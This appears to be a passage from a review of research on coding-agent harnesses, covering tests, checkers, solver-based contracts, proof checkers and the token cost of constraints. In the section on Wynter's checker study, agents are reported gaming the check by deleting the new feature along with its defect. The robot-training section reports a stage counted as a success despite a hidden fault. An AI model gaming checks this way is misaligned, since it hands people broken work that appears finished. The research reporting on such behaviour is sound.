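Tests helped much more when they gave the agent new information. In *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications*, Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026) had agents build 20 web applications. Every agent received a list of acceptance tests based on human-written requirements, such as posting a product and seeing it on the homepage. In the basic version, the agent could read the tests but had no tool for running them in a browser. The other versions added a testing agent that clicked through the application and reported any failures.

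These versions differed in how strictly the harness enforced testing. In the strictest, the agent built one feature at a time and had up to five attempts to make it pass before moving on. In the middle version, the agent built everything first, then the harness ran all the tests. In the loosest, the agent decided when to test and when to stop. The table shows the percentage of final checks passed, with partial passes counting half.

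| Model building the application | Model testing it | No testing tool | One feature at a time | Whole project | Agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.8 | 84.6 | 83.2 | 91.5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax-M3 | 65.1 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 87.3 |
| Qwen3.5 | Qwen3.5 | 75.0 | 79.8 | 70.6 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0 | 84.4 | 81.8 | 84.4 |

Sonnet and MiniMax gained 15 to 24 points, and neither needed strict enforcement. Sonnet did best when it could decide when to test, but 20 applications are too few to be sure of the ranking.

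Qwen3.5 gained little or nothing when it also did the testing. It often clicked on the wrong thing and then reported the application as broken. The builder wasted its attempts trying to fix faults that didn't exist, and in the strictest version it abandoned 49% of the features. With Sonnet as the tester, the share of abandoned features fell to 12%. An enforced check can therefore do harm if it raises too many false alarms, and a weaker model may benefit more from a better check than from a stricter one.

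The gains are probably larger than a team would see. Liang and colleagues based the development tests and the final checks on the same requirements, so agents could practice on the requirements they would later be scored on. A real team's tests miss some of what users want. Like Hu and colleagues, they also switched off the models' extended reasoning.

### Checks on specifications and plans

In spec-driven development, some checking happens before any code is written. In *Spec Kit Agents*, Taghavi and Bhavani (2026) had an agent write a specification, a plan and a task list before adding a feature to an existing project. They then added two kinds of hook. Discovery hooks search the project for relevant files and conventions before each stage. Validation hooks check the result of each stage, for example by checking whether the files named in a plan exist, and run tests and linters on the finished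 code.

The study used MiniMax-M2.5 to implement 32 features in five open-source projects, and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the results from 1 to 5. An agent that went straight to coding averaged 3.46, and one that wrote the three documents first averaged 3.51. Adding discovery hooks to the documents raised the average to 3.53, validation hooks to 3.57, and both together to 3.66. The gain of 0.15 from using both hooks rather than the documents alone is statistically significant but small, and human reviewers didn't see it. In blind comparisons of paired results from six features, they preferred the version without hooks 19 times and the version with hooks 8 times, and called 33 ties.

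The evidence on correctness is weaker still. Between 99.7% and 100% of the projects' existing tests passed in every version, which left almost no room for improvement. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bug reports, the pass rate was 56.5% without hooks and 58.2% with them, a difference of about five tasks that a rerun could easily produce. The SWE-bench runs also skipped the specification and plan, so they tested only the hooks around the coding stage.

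### Static analysis and a project's own rules

The study that found the largest gains from a project-level check tested rules that an agent can't easily work out from the code. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests to well-known open-source projects. Some defects broke a rule about which parts of the program may depend on which others. Others left out a test that the project requires for every new command. Three Claude models then used Claude Code either to review the changes on their own or to fix violations reported by CodeAssure, a commercial checker. Each report gave the location of the violation and the goal of the repair, but no solution.

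The table shows the percentage of runs that removed every defect, still compiled and kept the new feature.

| Model | Alone | With GitHub Copilot's review | With the checker, deletions allowed | With the full checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 (small) | 26 | 32 | 54 | 69 |
| Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | 46 | 46 | 70 | 90 |
| Fable 5.1 (large) | 45 | not tested | 85 | 93 |

All three models gained 43 to 48 points from the full checker, so here the benefit didn't shrink with model strength. These are some of the few results for recent closed models. When a defect was visible in the code, such as a call to a function that had been renamed, the models fixed it without the checker in 44 of 45 runs. They struggled with rules that existed only in the project's conventions. A stronger model can't deduce a convention that isn't evident from the code, which may be why Fable did no better than the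 cheaper Sonnet without the checker.

Agents also found a way to satisfy the rules without doing the job, by deleting the new feature along with its defect. Fable did this in 44 of 125 runs when working alone. It never did so with the full checker, which reports deleted files as a fault, but it did in 17 runs when that check was removed. The resulting gain of 8 points in successful repairs could be chance for Fable, but the gains for Haiku and Sonnet are statistically significant.

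Wynter works for the company that sells the checker, which is a clear conflict of interest. The company's team had configured the checker with each project's rules, including the kinds the planted defects would break. Agents with the checker got different instructions from those without it, and sometimes a second attempt. Agents couldn't compile code or run tests, which a real project harness would normally allow. Wynter didn't give the agents the same complete set of rules in a text file, so the experiment is better evidence for the value of knowing a project's rules than for the value of a separate checker.

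Ordinary static analysis, which examines code without running it, would have helped less. Nine free tools with their standard settings together found 8 of the 31 defects, and the Rust compiler found most of those. Several of the tools accept custom rules, but someone has to write them. *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (2025) also cites studies in which such tools raised false alarms and passed insecure code.

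A checker that misses errors can make a weaker model do worse. One pull request added a required argument to a function, which broke four existing calls, and the checker reported only one of them. Haiku fixed all four in every run without the checker, but in four of five runs with it, Haiku fixed only the reported call. With or without the checker's report, Sonnet and Fable gave the new argument a default value, which fixed all four calls at once.

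## Cases where the constraint does most of the work

Wynter's checker identified the project rules that agents had broken, but the agents still had to write the repairs. In some engineering tasks, software can work out the details of a solution from a few decisions by the model, or check the result precisely enough to catch the model's mistakes. This can produce much larger gains than a plan or a linter.

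### Circuit boards without coordinates

The components on a printed circuit board and the copper tracks connecting them must satisfy many rules at once. Tracks need a minimum clearance, every connection must be complete, and some components must sit close together. Moving one component to satisfy one rule can break several others. *RAC* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests a "relational agent contract", which specifies what the agent decides and what its tools work out.

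Under the contract, the agent can see exact positions but can't enter any. It can only state relations between named objects, such as "capacitor C1 close to chip U1". A solver considers all the relations together to compute positions and tracks. A separate checker measures the finished board without relying on the solver's report. If a check fails, the agent learns which one and which objects were involved, and can revise its relations.

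In one task, a connector had to sit at the top edge of the board, three capacitors near particular pins of a chip, and two pairs of filter components close together. GPT-5.6 Luna submitted eight relations. One put the connector on the top edge, three put the capacitors "tight" against their pins, and the other four kept each filter pair together and near the chip. The solver chose the positions and drew the tracks. The checker measured the connector at 1.00 mm from the edge, the capacitors at 1.50 to 2.00 mm from their pins, and the filter pairs at 2.69 and 3.04 mm across. It found that every connection was complete and no rule was broken.

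The main experiment compared the contract with five other interfaces on 98 tasks, using nine models and at most five model calls per task. A board passed only if it satisfied every rule. The table gives the average over the nine models.

| What the agent does | Boards passed |
|---|---|
| Writes coordinates and track paths | 23.2% |
| Writes coordinates, with Python for calculations | 21.0% |
| Chooses among layouts proposed by the tools | 37.4% |
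| States relations one at a time | 62.4% |
| Passes on general requirements and leaves the rest to the tools | 74.0% |
| States all relations together (the contract) | 90.9% |

Letting models run calculations in Python didn't help, so arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle. A stronger model didn't help much either. No model passed more than 32% of the tasks when it had to write coordinates, while eight of the nine passed at least 89% under the contract.

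The fairest comparison is with the agents that passed on only general requirements, since software handles the geometry in both versions. Handing the whole layout to software raised the average by 51 points, and letting the agent choose the relations added another 17. So most of the gain came from having software do the layout instead of the model, but the model's choice of relations still mattered.

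Zheng and colleagues then repeated the comparison between coordinates and the contract in four harnesses, with two models.

| Model and harness | Passed with coordinates | Passed with the contract | Tokens with coordinates | Tokens with the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | | | | |
| Minimal loop | 29.6% | 92.9% | 22,900 | 16,100 |
| Codex CLI | 24.5% | 91.8% | 71,400 | 53,200 |
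| Claude Code | 26.5% | 91.8% | 81,900 | 60,000 |
| OpenCode | 25.5% | 92.9% | 47,400 | 35,100 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | | | | |
| Minimal loop | 26.5% | 95.9% | 22,400 | 14,500 |
| Codex CLI | 22.7% | 93.9% | 69,800 | 64,900 |
| Claude Code | 32.7% | 94.9% | 84,800 | 78,800 |
| OpenCode | 26.5% | 93.9% | 47,600 | 38,400 |

The contract raised the pass rate from 22.7–32.7% to 91.8–95.9%. With the contract, switching harness changed the result by at most two boards, which fits Liu and Han's finding that the choice of product matters little for correctness. The contract also reduced token use in every case, by 25–30% with Luna and 7–35% with Sol. But the choice of harness affected token use more. Sol used more than three times as many tokens in Claude Code with the contract as in the minimal loop without it, mainly because Claude Code's standing prompt is much longer.

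The size of the gain depends partly on how well the tasks suited the contract. Agents could state relations such as alignment, symmetry and closeness to an edge, and the tasks tested much the same relations. On a separate set of 26 made-up placement problems, agents using the contract produced a passing board in only 153 of 234 attempts (65%).

Storing relations had another advantage on the 153 successful boards. Zheng and colleagues made each board 20% smaller, then 20% larger, and also tried smaller components. Rerunning the solver with the old relations gave a valid layout in 89.5% of cases, with no new model calls. Three methods that didn't use the relations gave valid layouts in 65.6% of cases between them, even when the researchers picked the best of the three afterwards.

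### When the solver needs no model

Zheng and colleagues also tested the contract on 30 standard scheduling problems, in which jobs have to share a set of machines. Under the contract, the agent ranked the jobs by priority and wrote up to eight rules about which operation had to finish before another began. A solver then built the schedule. In the comparison version, the agent wrote a Python program that could send the same instructions to the same solver or calculate the start times itself. A schedule passed if it was valid and at most 25% longer than the best possible one. The agent produced a passing schedule 96.3% of the time under the contract and 59.6% of the time with Python.

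The researchers also ran the solver without a model on 20 of the 30 problems, giving it the jobs in their original order and no extra rules, and it passed all 20. Most of the problems could therefore be passed without a model's decisions, and the Python version did worse because its programs often made poor use of a solver that would have passed alone. A model could still improve a schedule slightly. In one example, GPT-5.6 Sol added a single rule that shortened the schedule from 892 time units to 890, the best possible, but both would have passed.

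*How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (Jung and Son, 2026) tests how much of an agent's success depends on its model. The agent played a version of Battleship on an 8-by-8 grid. It had 40 shots to find 14 ship cells, could ask up to 15 questions about where the ships were, and received some false information. Jung and Son started with a player that had no model and added one layer at a time.

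The first layer is a program that estimates how likely each cell is to contain a ship and fires at the most likely one. The second simulates possible moves and chooses the shot or question that should narrow down the possibilities most. The third changes the strategy according to fixed rules when the program's predictions keep failing. Only the fourth layer uses a language model, which may suggest a change of strategy at those moments. For comparison, other models played without any of these layers. Each setup played 54 games.

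| Player | Games won | Turns that used a model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability estimates only | 27 | None |
| With planning | 40 | None |
| With planning and rules for changing strategy | 30 | None |
| With planning and a model that can change strategy | 29 | 4.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout alone | 0 | All |
| GPT-5 nano alone | 16 | All |
| GPT-5 mini alone | 42 | All |

Planning, which didn't call a model, won 13 more games. By a rough calculation, a gain that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. But the planning player also asked about 12 questions per game, and the first player asked none. Jung and Son didn't test a player that asked questions without planning, so they can't separate the benefit of planning from that of more information.

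The experiment was a weak test of what a model could add, because it used a small model running on the researchers' own computer and added it to a version that was already winning fewer games. Much of the drop from 40 wins was probably due to a different policy on questions, introduced with the third layer. GPT-5 mini won 42 games alone, so a good enough model could match the planning program, though it would need a model call every turn. The researchers did not test GPT-5 mini together with the planning program.

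In both studies, a conventional algorithm did well because someone could write the whole problem down in advance. A scheduling problem consists of a list of jobs, machines and times, and Battleship has a small board with known rules. A bug report rarely describes the whole problem, so the results are weak evidence of how far software could replace a model in ordinary coding.

### Proof checkers

Unlike a solver, which makes some of the agent's decisions for it, a proof checker controls only what counts as finished. Lean and Rocq are the best-known examples. The agent writes a statement and a proof in a formal language, and the checker rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from definitions, axioms and earlier results. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it then doesn't matter if a model makes up nonsense, because the agent has to try again.

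A proof checker allows an agent to work with very little supervision. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. It wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate results. Because the checker verifies the proof, people don't have to review all of that text, which they couldn't do in a reasonable time.

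Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a still larger project, to formalize the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, the mathematical objects that describe symmetry. Its original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

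The agents couldn't simply translate the articles, because the checker rejects faulty steps even in published proofs. Axiom had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where the project found an issue in a published argument and used a different one, as Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. But the agents had plenty of guidance, with a blueprint of the whole proof to start from and people directing them throughout.

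The same method works on software. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work builds on fuzz tests, which check whether a library fails on a large number of generated inputs. The proofs instead cover every input up to a size limit, and they found bugs that had gone undetected for years. A typical proof is about 600,000 lines long, and *Pre-QED* (2026) says it needs essentially no manual review.

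### Proving the right statement

A checker guarantees that a proof establishes its statement, but someone still has to make sure that the statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and that Lean accepts as well-formed. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

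That mistake would be noticed, because no agent could prove the statement. A more dangerous mistake makes a false claim provable. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a model that had to formalize the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so a checker would accept a proof of the wrong answer.

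Such errors are common when models write the statements. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which an agent got 89.5% of graduate-level mathematical statements past Lean's basic checks, but only 60.5% kept the original meaning. In another study, models wrote formal descriptions of existing software. Nearly all the descriptions had correct syntax, but they scored only about 46% on agreement with the code. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in stressing the difficulty, but the figures come from other researchers.

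For software, a statement can also be correct and still leave out much of what users need. Most of the fuzz tests behind Anthropic's proofs check that a library doesn't crash, not that it gives the right answer. Some check more, for example that compressing a file and then decompressing it returns the original. The proofs also assume that their model of the processor and operating system is accurate, and they cover only programs that run in a single thread. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that agents helped prove that xv6, a small operating system kernel, doesn't crash. The work exposed 11 bugs, but it doesn't prove that every process keeps making progress, so a kernel that hung forever might still satisfy the theorem.

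### What the successful cases have in common

All of these projects had an exact check. A measurement in millimeters or a step in a proof is either right or wrong, and checking it doesn't depend on a model's judgment. The weaker testing agent in Liang and colleagues' study raised many false alarms, so a problem it reported might not be real.

The check must also use little enough time and memory to run many times. Checking a board takes seconds or minutes, but checking a very large proof as a whole can take a lot of computation. Xena describes an attempt to check Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in which an ordinary computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. An agent can avoid most of this computation while it works by checking one small result at a time.

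The specification has to cover everything that matters, because an agent can get anything it omits wrong and still pass the check. This happened with the unused definitions in Dhruv and colleagues' translation project. Complete specifications are easiest to write for parts of a system that are far from the user. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can define precisely what the engine should do, but they have no formula for making the seat comfortable.

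It should also help if the agent can understand why it failed. The circuit-board contract reports the conflicting relations, the size of each violation and which requirements the agent may relax. There is less evidence for this condition than for the others, because Zheng and colleagues didn't test the contract without those reports. In the scheduling problems, 93.7% of first attempts under the contract passed before any feedback, and 96.3% of final attempts passed, so feedback can't have added much there.

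### Who writes the contract

One objection to a contract of this kind is that it moves work to the people who build the tools instead of removing it. The objection applies to Zheng and colleagues' experiment with code for microcontrollers, the small computers inside devices, in which the agent filled in a short plan and software turned the plan into code. Across 998 comparable cases, 72.1% of the results passed, compared with 50.9% for the best of three versions in which the agent wrote the code itself. Working under the contract also took 39% fewer tokens than that version.

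One task asked for a light that repeatedly fades in and out. The agent chose the tool's operation for this kind of fade and filled in the light's name, the timing and the size of each step. The tool already included the control loop, so the agent didn't have to write it. If a customer wanted a pattern that none of the tool's operations could produce, a developer would have to extend the tool or let the agent write ordinary code.

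The objection is weaker when the specification already exists. Anthropic could use fuzz tests that developers had written for another purpose, and circuit-board designers already have software that checks design rules. The objection is also weaker when the specification is much shorter than the work it controls. To confirm that Axiom proved the right theorem, a person has to understand about 5,600 lines of definitions rather than all 43.1 million lines of the formalization. Checking those definitions is still demanding. Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification, and considers the existence of the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

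Whether a contract saves time also depends on how often it is reused. A contract for circuit boards could serve thousands of designs, while a contract for a single unusual feature might take longer to write than the feature. As one indication of the effort involved, Zheng and colleagues needed 191 lines of code to extend their system to simple logic circuits, but they relied on an existing library to construct the circuits, and none had more than four inputs. They don't report how long they took to build the solver, the checker and the list of relations for circuit boards, so a team can't calculate how many boards it would have to design before the contract saved time.

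## Whether constraints save time and money during a run

A constraint raises the cost of a run by adding text to the prompt or steps to the work, but it may also lower the cost by preventing other steps, such as a repeated search or a failed attempt. It saves money overall only if the steps it prevents would have cost more than the text or steps it adds.

### How the tokens add up

Because the harness sends the whole conversation again at every step, each call contains a fixed prefix (the standing instructions, tool descriptions and rules files) and everything that has happened since. If the prefix is P tokens long and each step adds g tokens of history, then n steps use a total of

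nP + g·n(n − 1)/2

input tokens. The first term grows in proportion to the number of steps. The second grows roughly with its square, so a run with twice as many steps has about four times as much history to send.

Suppose each step adds 1,500 tokens. Over 40 steps, a light harness with a 2,000-token prefix uses 1.25 million input tokens, and a heavier one with a 25,000-token prefix uses 2.17 million. But if the heavier harness's extra tools and rules let the agent finish in 25 steps, it uses only 1.08 million. It breaks even at about 27 steps, so it has to eliminate about a third of the steps to offset its longer prefix.

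Liu and Han similarly found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash used more tokens on the hard tasks in mini-SWE-agent than in Claude Code, even though Claude Code's prefix is about 20 times as long. It took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code. GLM-5.3-Flash took about the same number of steps in both harnesses, and Claude Code cost roughly twice as much. Liu and Han don't identify which part of Claude Code reduced DeepSeek's steps, so a constraint may not be the cause.

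Benchmark tasks are also shorter than ordinary work. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed two public collections of users' sessions with Claude Code and Codex, which averaged 84 and 87 steps per session. In the example above, the longer prefix raises the total by 74% over 40 steps but by only 35% over 85. Benchmark tasks therefore exaggerate the relative cost of a long prefix and understate what a team can save by preventing steps.

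### Prompt caching

Providers charge much less for input they have already processed. Park and colleagues paid $4.40 per million tokens for ordinary input to Claude Opus 5.5. Storing new input in the cache cost $5.50 per million, and reading it back on a later call cost $0.22. The table applies these prices to the three examples, leaving out the cost of the model's output.

| Prefix and steps | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
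|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens, 40 steps | 1.25 million | $5.50 | $0.59 |
| 25,000 tokens, 40 steps | 2.17 million | $9.55 | $0.92 |
| 25,000 tokens, 25 steps | 1.08 million | $4.73 | $0.56 |

Caching lowers the cost of input by about 90% in each case and cuts the extra cost of the longer prefix over 40 steps from about $4 to 33 cents. But the discount varies between vendors. According to Liu and Han, a cached token costs 3% of the normal price from the vendor of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 29% from the vendor of GLM-5.3-Flash, so a long prefix is a much bigger expense with the second.

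The user pays for every cached token on every call, though at a discount. Park and colleagues found that these charges made up as much as 73% of the cost of long sessions. Even when a search returns almost nothing, the user pays for the model to reread the whole history. Once the prompt reaches 100,000 tokens, each rereading costs 2.2 cents at the prices above, the same as 1,000 tokens of output.

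A harness that switches tool lists between planning and editing loses the cache discount on the next call. With a 60,000-token prompt, that call costs 33 cents instead of about 1 cent. The 33 cents is more than half the input cost of a 40-step run with the light harness. A harness can avoid this by keeping the tool list fixed and having software reject any edit made before the plan is approved.

Caching also saves time. *aftermarket harnesses*, a post by a technology investor, cites a study of 500 long agent sessions in which caching cut costs by 41 to 80% and the wait for the model's first token by 13 to 31%.

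Reducing the number of steps doesn't always lower the cost. When Park and colleagues told GPT-6 Luna to combine tool calls where it could, it took 19% fewer steps. But it also made more tool calls in total and took in more new text, so its cost rose by 2%.

Caching faults and measurement errors can also distort cost comparisons. imec's *Does your harness matter more than your model?* warns that caching errors and agents stuck in loops can inflate a bill. Arjmandi recalculated every cost figure in *Harness or Model?* after finding that the study had misinterpreted the harnesses' reports of token use.

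### A fixed sequence of steps

One of the tightest constraints is to decide every step in advance. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (Dhage, 2026) tested this on two small office tasks. In one, the agent calculated expected losses on 12 loans, four of them deliberately invalid; in the other, it classified ten clauses of a contract. The harness took the agent through four states (load the data, validate it, calculate or classify, and report) and allowed one tool in each. It checked each tool's output before moving on and retried a limited number of times after a failure. In the comparison version, the agent called the same tools freely.

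Dhage ran each version 100 times per task with two small open-weight models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-27B. The main measure was the share of runs whose entire trace matched the most common trace. The fixed sequence significantly raised this share in one of the four pairings of task and model, significantly lowered it in two and made no clear difference in the fourth.

According to the traces, this was because the runs differed only in the wording of a plan that the model wrote at the start. The agents were already calling the same tools in the same order and getting the same results, but a run that called a step "load_document" didn't match one that called it "Load Document".

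Dhage then required the plan to be a list of states and tools, and had software reject any plan that didn't fit the fixed sequence. The table shows the share of matching runs. The last two columns compare the checked-plan version with the free agent.

| Task and model | Free agent | Fixed sequence | Fixed sequence and checked plan | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen | 91% | 93% | 98% | −14.8% | −14.2% |
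| Contract, Qwen | 79% | 68% | 100% | −16.7% | −24.7% |
| Loans, Gemma | 42% | 55% | 100% | −15.9% | +47.0% |
| Contract, Gemma | 56% | 38% | 100% | −16.5% | +41.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a perfect score for all four pairings, but its results table shows 98% for Qwen on the loans, where the model twice failed to call the required tool. The near-perfect scores are also partly a result of how the harness logged plans. Once a plan passed the check, the harness logged a standard version of it instead of the model's own wording, so differences in wording could no longer appear in the trace, whether or not the model had become more consistent.

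The token saving came from the fixed sequence and doesn't depend on how the plan was logged. Checking the plan increased token use by 2 to 5%. A calculation from Dhage's figures puts the saving from the sequence alone at 17 to 20%.

Time is harder to interpret. Dhage suggests that Gemma was slower because the harness rejected more of its plans, but didn't count the rejections. Rejections can't fully explain the slowdown, since the same figures imply that Gemma was already about 20% slower with the fixed sequence alone. The models also ran on a shared service, and Dhage tested the checked plan after the other two versions, so changes in server load may have affected the times.

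Dhage knew the correct order of steps for both tasks beforehand, and the unconstrained agents nearly always got the right answer. Bug fixes rarely have a correct order of steps that is known in advance, so the result is more relevant to routine jobs that a team repeats many times. An ordinary program with no model might be even cheaper for some of those jobs.

### Checks between stages

A check is more likely to save more time than it takes in a longer engineering job, because an early mistake can waste hours of later work. *HARBOR* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness for training robots by trial and error in a simulator. The harness splits the job into stages, such as installing the software, building the simulated task and designing the reward that scores the robot's performance. Each stage ends with a gate, a set of checks the result must pass before the next stage begins.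 For example, the harness sends random commands to the simulated robot and checks whether its arm reaches the commanded position. After a failure, the agent gets the error and tries again. After a fixed number of failures, the harness asks the user for help.

Li and colleagues tested the harness on a simple task, training a robot to push a cube. The task had five stages, with ten attempts at each. They compared the harness with an agent that had no harness of this kind and with three versions of the harness that each lacked one part. The last column shows the cost of all five stages divided by the average number that succeeded.

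| Version | Successful stages | Time | Cost | Cost per successful stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full harness | 48 of 50 | 44 min | $70.90 | $14.80 |
| Without gates | 41 of 50 | 33 min | $79.70 | $19.40 |
| Without separate, parallel subagents | 46 of 50 | 83 min | $130.68 | $28.40 |
| Without templates and past experience | 32 of 50 | 54 min | $120.27 | $37.60 |
| Free agent | 29 of 50 | 186 min | $182.15 | $62.80 |

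The full harness was more reliable than the free agent, took less than a quarter of the time and cost less than half as much. The gates account for only a small part of the saving. Removing them raised the cost by $9, compared with $49 for the templates and experience and $60 for the subagents. As expected from the formula, the subagents save money because each starts with a short history, so there is less to reread. The agents reread 28 million tokens of cached text in the full harness and 65 million without subagents.

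The gates appear to have paid for themselves in the last stage, in which the agent tunes the training. That stage cost $14.20 with gates and $41.50 without, while the gates added a total of $23 to the cost of three middle stages. Supporters of tight constraints expect this pattern, with early checks replacing later repairs. Without gates, one stage was also reported as a success despite a hidden fault in the code that draws the simulation, so the count of 41 successful stages is too high.

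The version without gates was nevertheless the fastest. It finished 11 minutes sooner than the full harness, and even after allowing for its failures, it took 8 minutes per successful stage compared with 9. A team that can easily spot failures might reasonably prefer it. The smaller differences in the table are uncertain because each stage had only ten attempts, and the researchers who built the harness chose the test. Robot training is also unusually well suited to gates because a simulator can check most intermediate results automatically.

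### Limits on tool calls

A harness can also limit the number of steps directly. In *Harness Pro* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2026), agents studied traces of past runs and rewrote a harness to make it cheaper and more successful. Several of the resulting harnesses gave each task a budget of tool calls. One reminded the agent after 14 calls to avoid redundant checks, reminded it after 26 to concentrate on finishing, and blocked further calls after 44. It added the reminders to the end of tool results, so the cached part of the prompt stayed unchanged.

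GPT-5.5 passed 59% of 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks in the original Codex harness, at an average cost of $1.88. In the middle version of the rewritten harness, it passed 79% at an average cost of $1.26 and took about the same time. The budget was only one of many changes, which also included shorter instructions, compressed tool output and a level of reasoning matched to each task.

In a separate test that gives a better idea of the budget's effect, Pan and colleagues added budget reminders to a harness produced by another method. On Terminal-Bench 2, the average cost fell from $1.09 to $0.92 with no change in the pass rate. On SWE-bench Pro, it fell from $2.68 to $1.75, but the pass rate dropped from 80% to 75%. Cost per solved task still fell by about 30%, from $3.35 to $2.33. The five lost tasks could be due to chance, but a limit may also stop an agent that needed a few more steps. Whether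 the saving is worthwhile depends on the cost of a person's time when the agent fails.

These findings fit Fan and colleagues' result that planning saved money with stronger models by discouraging unnecessary rechecking. They suggest that constraints don't always add overhead. A rule about when to stop can be one of the cheapest constraints a team adds, because it needs little text and can prevent many calls.

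### Harnesses that add steps

Other constraints make the agent do more work. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) ran six open-weight models and Claude Sonnet 5 on 24 coding tasks in two harnesses, Claude Code and the much smaller pi. Claude Code's prefix was 12 to 15 times as long as pi's, and agents took 2 to 7 times as many turns in Claude Code. They succeeded about equally often in both harnesses, but each success cost 5 to 30 times as much in Claude Code.

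The formula shows how two moderate differences can produce such a large gap. If each step adds 1,500 tokens, a harness with a 2,000-token prefix that finishes in 10 steps uses 87,500 input tokens. One with a 25,000-token prefix that takes 40 steps uses 2.17 million, about 25 times as many. With caching at Opus 5.5's prices, the second harness's input costs about 9 times as much as the first's.

Much of the extra work in Claude Code was testing. About half of its tool calls ran tests, compared with 22% in pi. Weinberger and Hozez also had a model grade 2,801 traces for redundant verification, or checks of facts the agent had already established. The runs with the most redundancy had a median cost 18 times that of runs with none and took three times as long, but didn't succeed more often. In the most extreme case, an agent reran a passing test suite six times. Agents may repeat checks more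 on tasks they find confusing, so the repetition may not have caused all of the difference in cost.

The study also changed individual instructions while keeping the harness the same, which gives better evidence of cause. Asking for unusually strong certainty made the open models write 1.3 to 1.9 times as much reasoning, and typically added one or two tool calls after the agent had succeeded. Asking for several approaches before choosing one multiplied the reasoning by 2.4 to 7.4. Agents succeeded in 95.2% of runs with that instruction and 96.5% without it. Repeating the task in the prompt added almost nothing to the cost, so the extra cost came from the work the instructions required rather than their length.

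Instructions can also limit an agent's work. When the prompt defined the scope, called for the smallest sufficient change and specified when to stop, cost didn't rise measurably and one model reasoned less. But on a task with an ambiguous specification, agents with this instruction failed the hidden tests in three of five runs because they stopped before reading a requirements file in the repository. Without the instruction, they failed in none of the five runs. The sample is tiny, but it illustrates the danger of rewarding an agent for finishing early.

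Nearly all the tasks in the main experiment were easy for these models, so extra checking had few failures to prevent. *HarnessTax* (2026), a study from UC Berkeley and Arena that ran seven models in Claude Code, Codex CLI and pi, has the same limitation. The harness hardly affected the success rate but changed the cost by up to five times. According to Fuentes Leone's summary of the results, *Same model, 5x the bill, depending on the harness* (2026), Claude Fable 5 passed about 97% of tasks in all three harnesses but cost twice as much in Claude Code as in pi. Claude Code's first call carried ten times as much text as pi's. Because the model failed only about 3% of tasks, more checking could not have raised its success rate much.

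Token counts can make these gaps look even larger. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found a 40-fold difference between harnesses in tokens per solved task, which it equates with about 40 times the spending, all else being equal. If most of the extra tokens are cached, the difference in the bill will be smaller. The study also found that the agent did nothing in about two turns per task in OpenCode. Each of these turns made the user wait for a model call and gave anyone supervising the run more to read.

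Many of the differences between these products are unrelated to constraints. Park and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex could easily cost twice as much as two bare harnesses the researchers wrote, with similar accuracy. Many of the additional instructions in the first model call concerned the user's experience, such as how to display data in a terminal.

A harness's default settings also affect cost. DeepSeek's harness used intensive reasoning on every request by default. When Weinberger and Hozez lowered that setting, the cost of running Claude Sonnet 5 fell by 75%, and all 15 runs succeeded either way. A similar change in Claude Code saved only about 19%.

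### Paying for a check the model may not need

*Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026) describes a test by the software engineer Naresh Jain that comes closer to the decision a team faces, because it varied the project harness. Agents built a web service for handling orders that had to respond correctly to many kinds of failure, such as an order that timed out. The harness gave some agents machine-readable specifications, worked examples of the failures and instructions for checking their work against them, while the other agents got only the task. Jain ran each version ten times and judged the results with 178 tests that the agents never saw.

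GPT-6 Sol passed every test in all ten runs, with or without the harness. With the harness, it used 10.5 times as many tokens, took nearly three times as long and cost $2.68 per attempt instead of $0.41. A cheaper model passed in three of ten runs without the harness and in all ten with it. Each success with the cheaper model and the harness cost less than one run of GPT-6 Sol without the harness.

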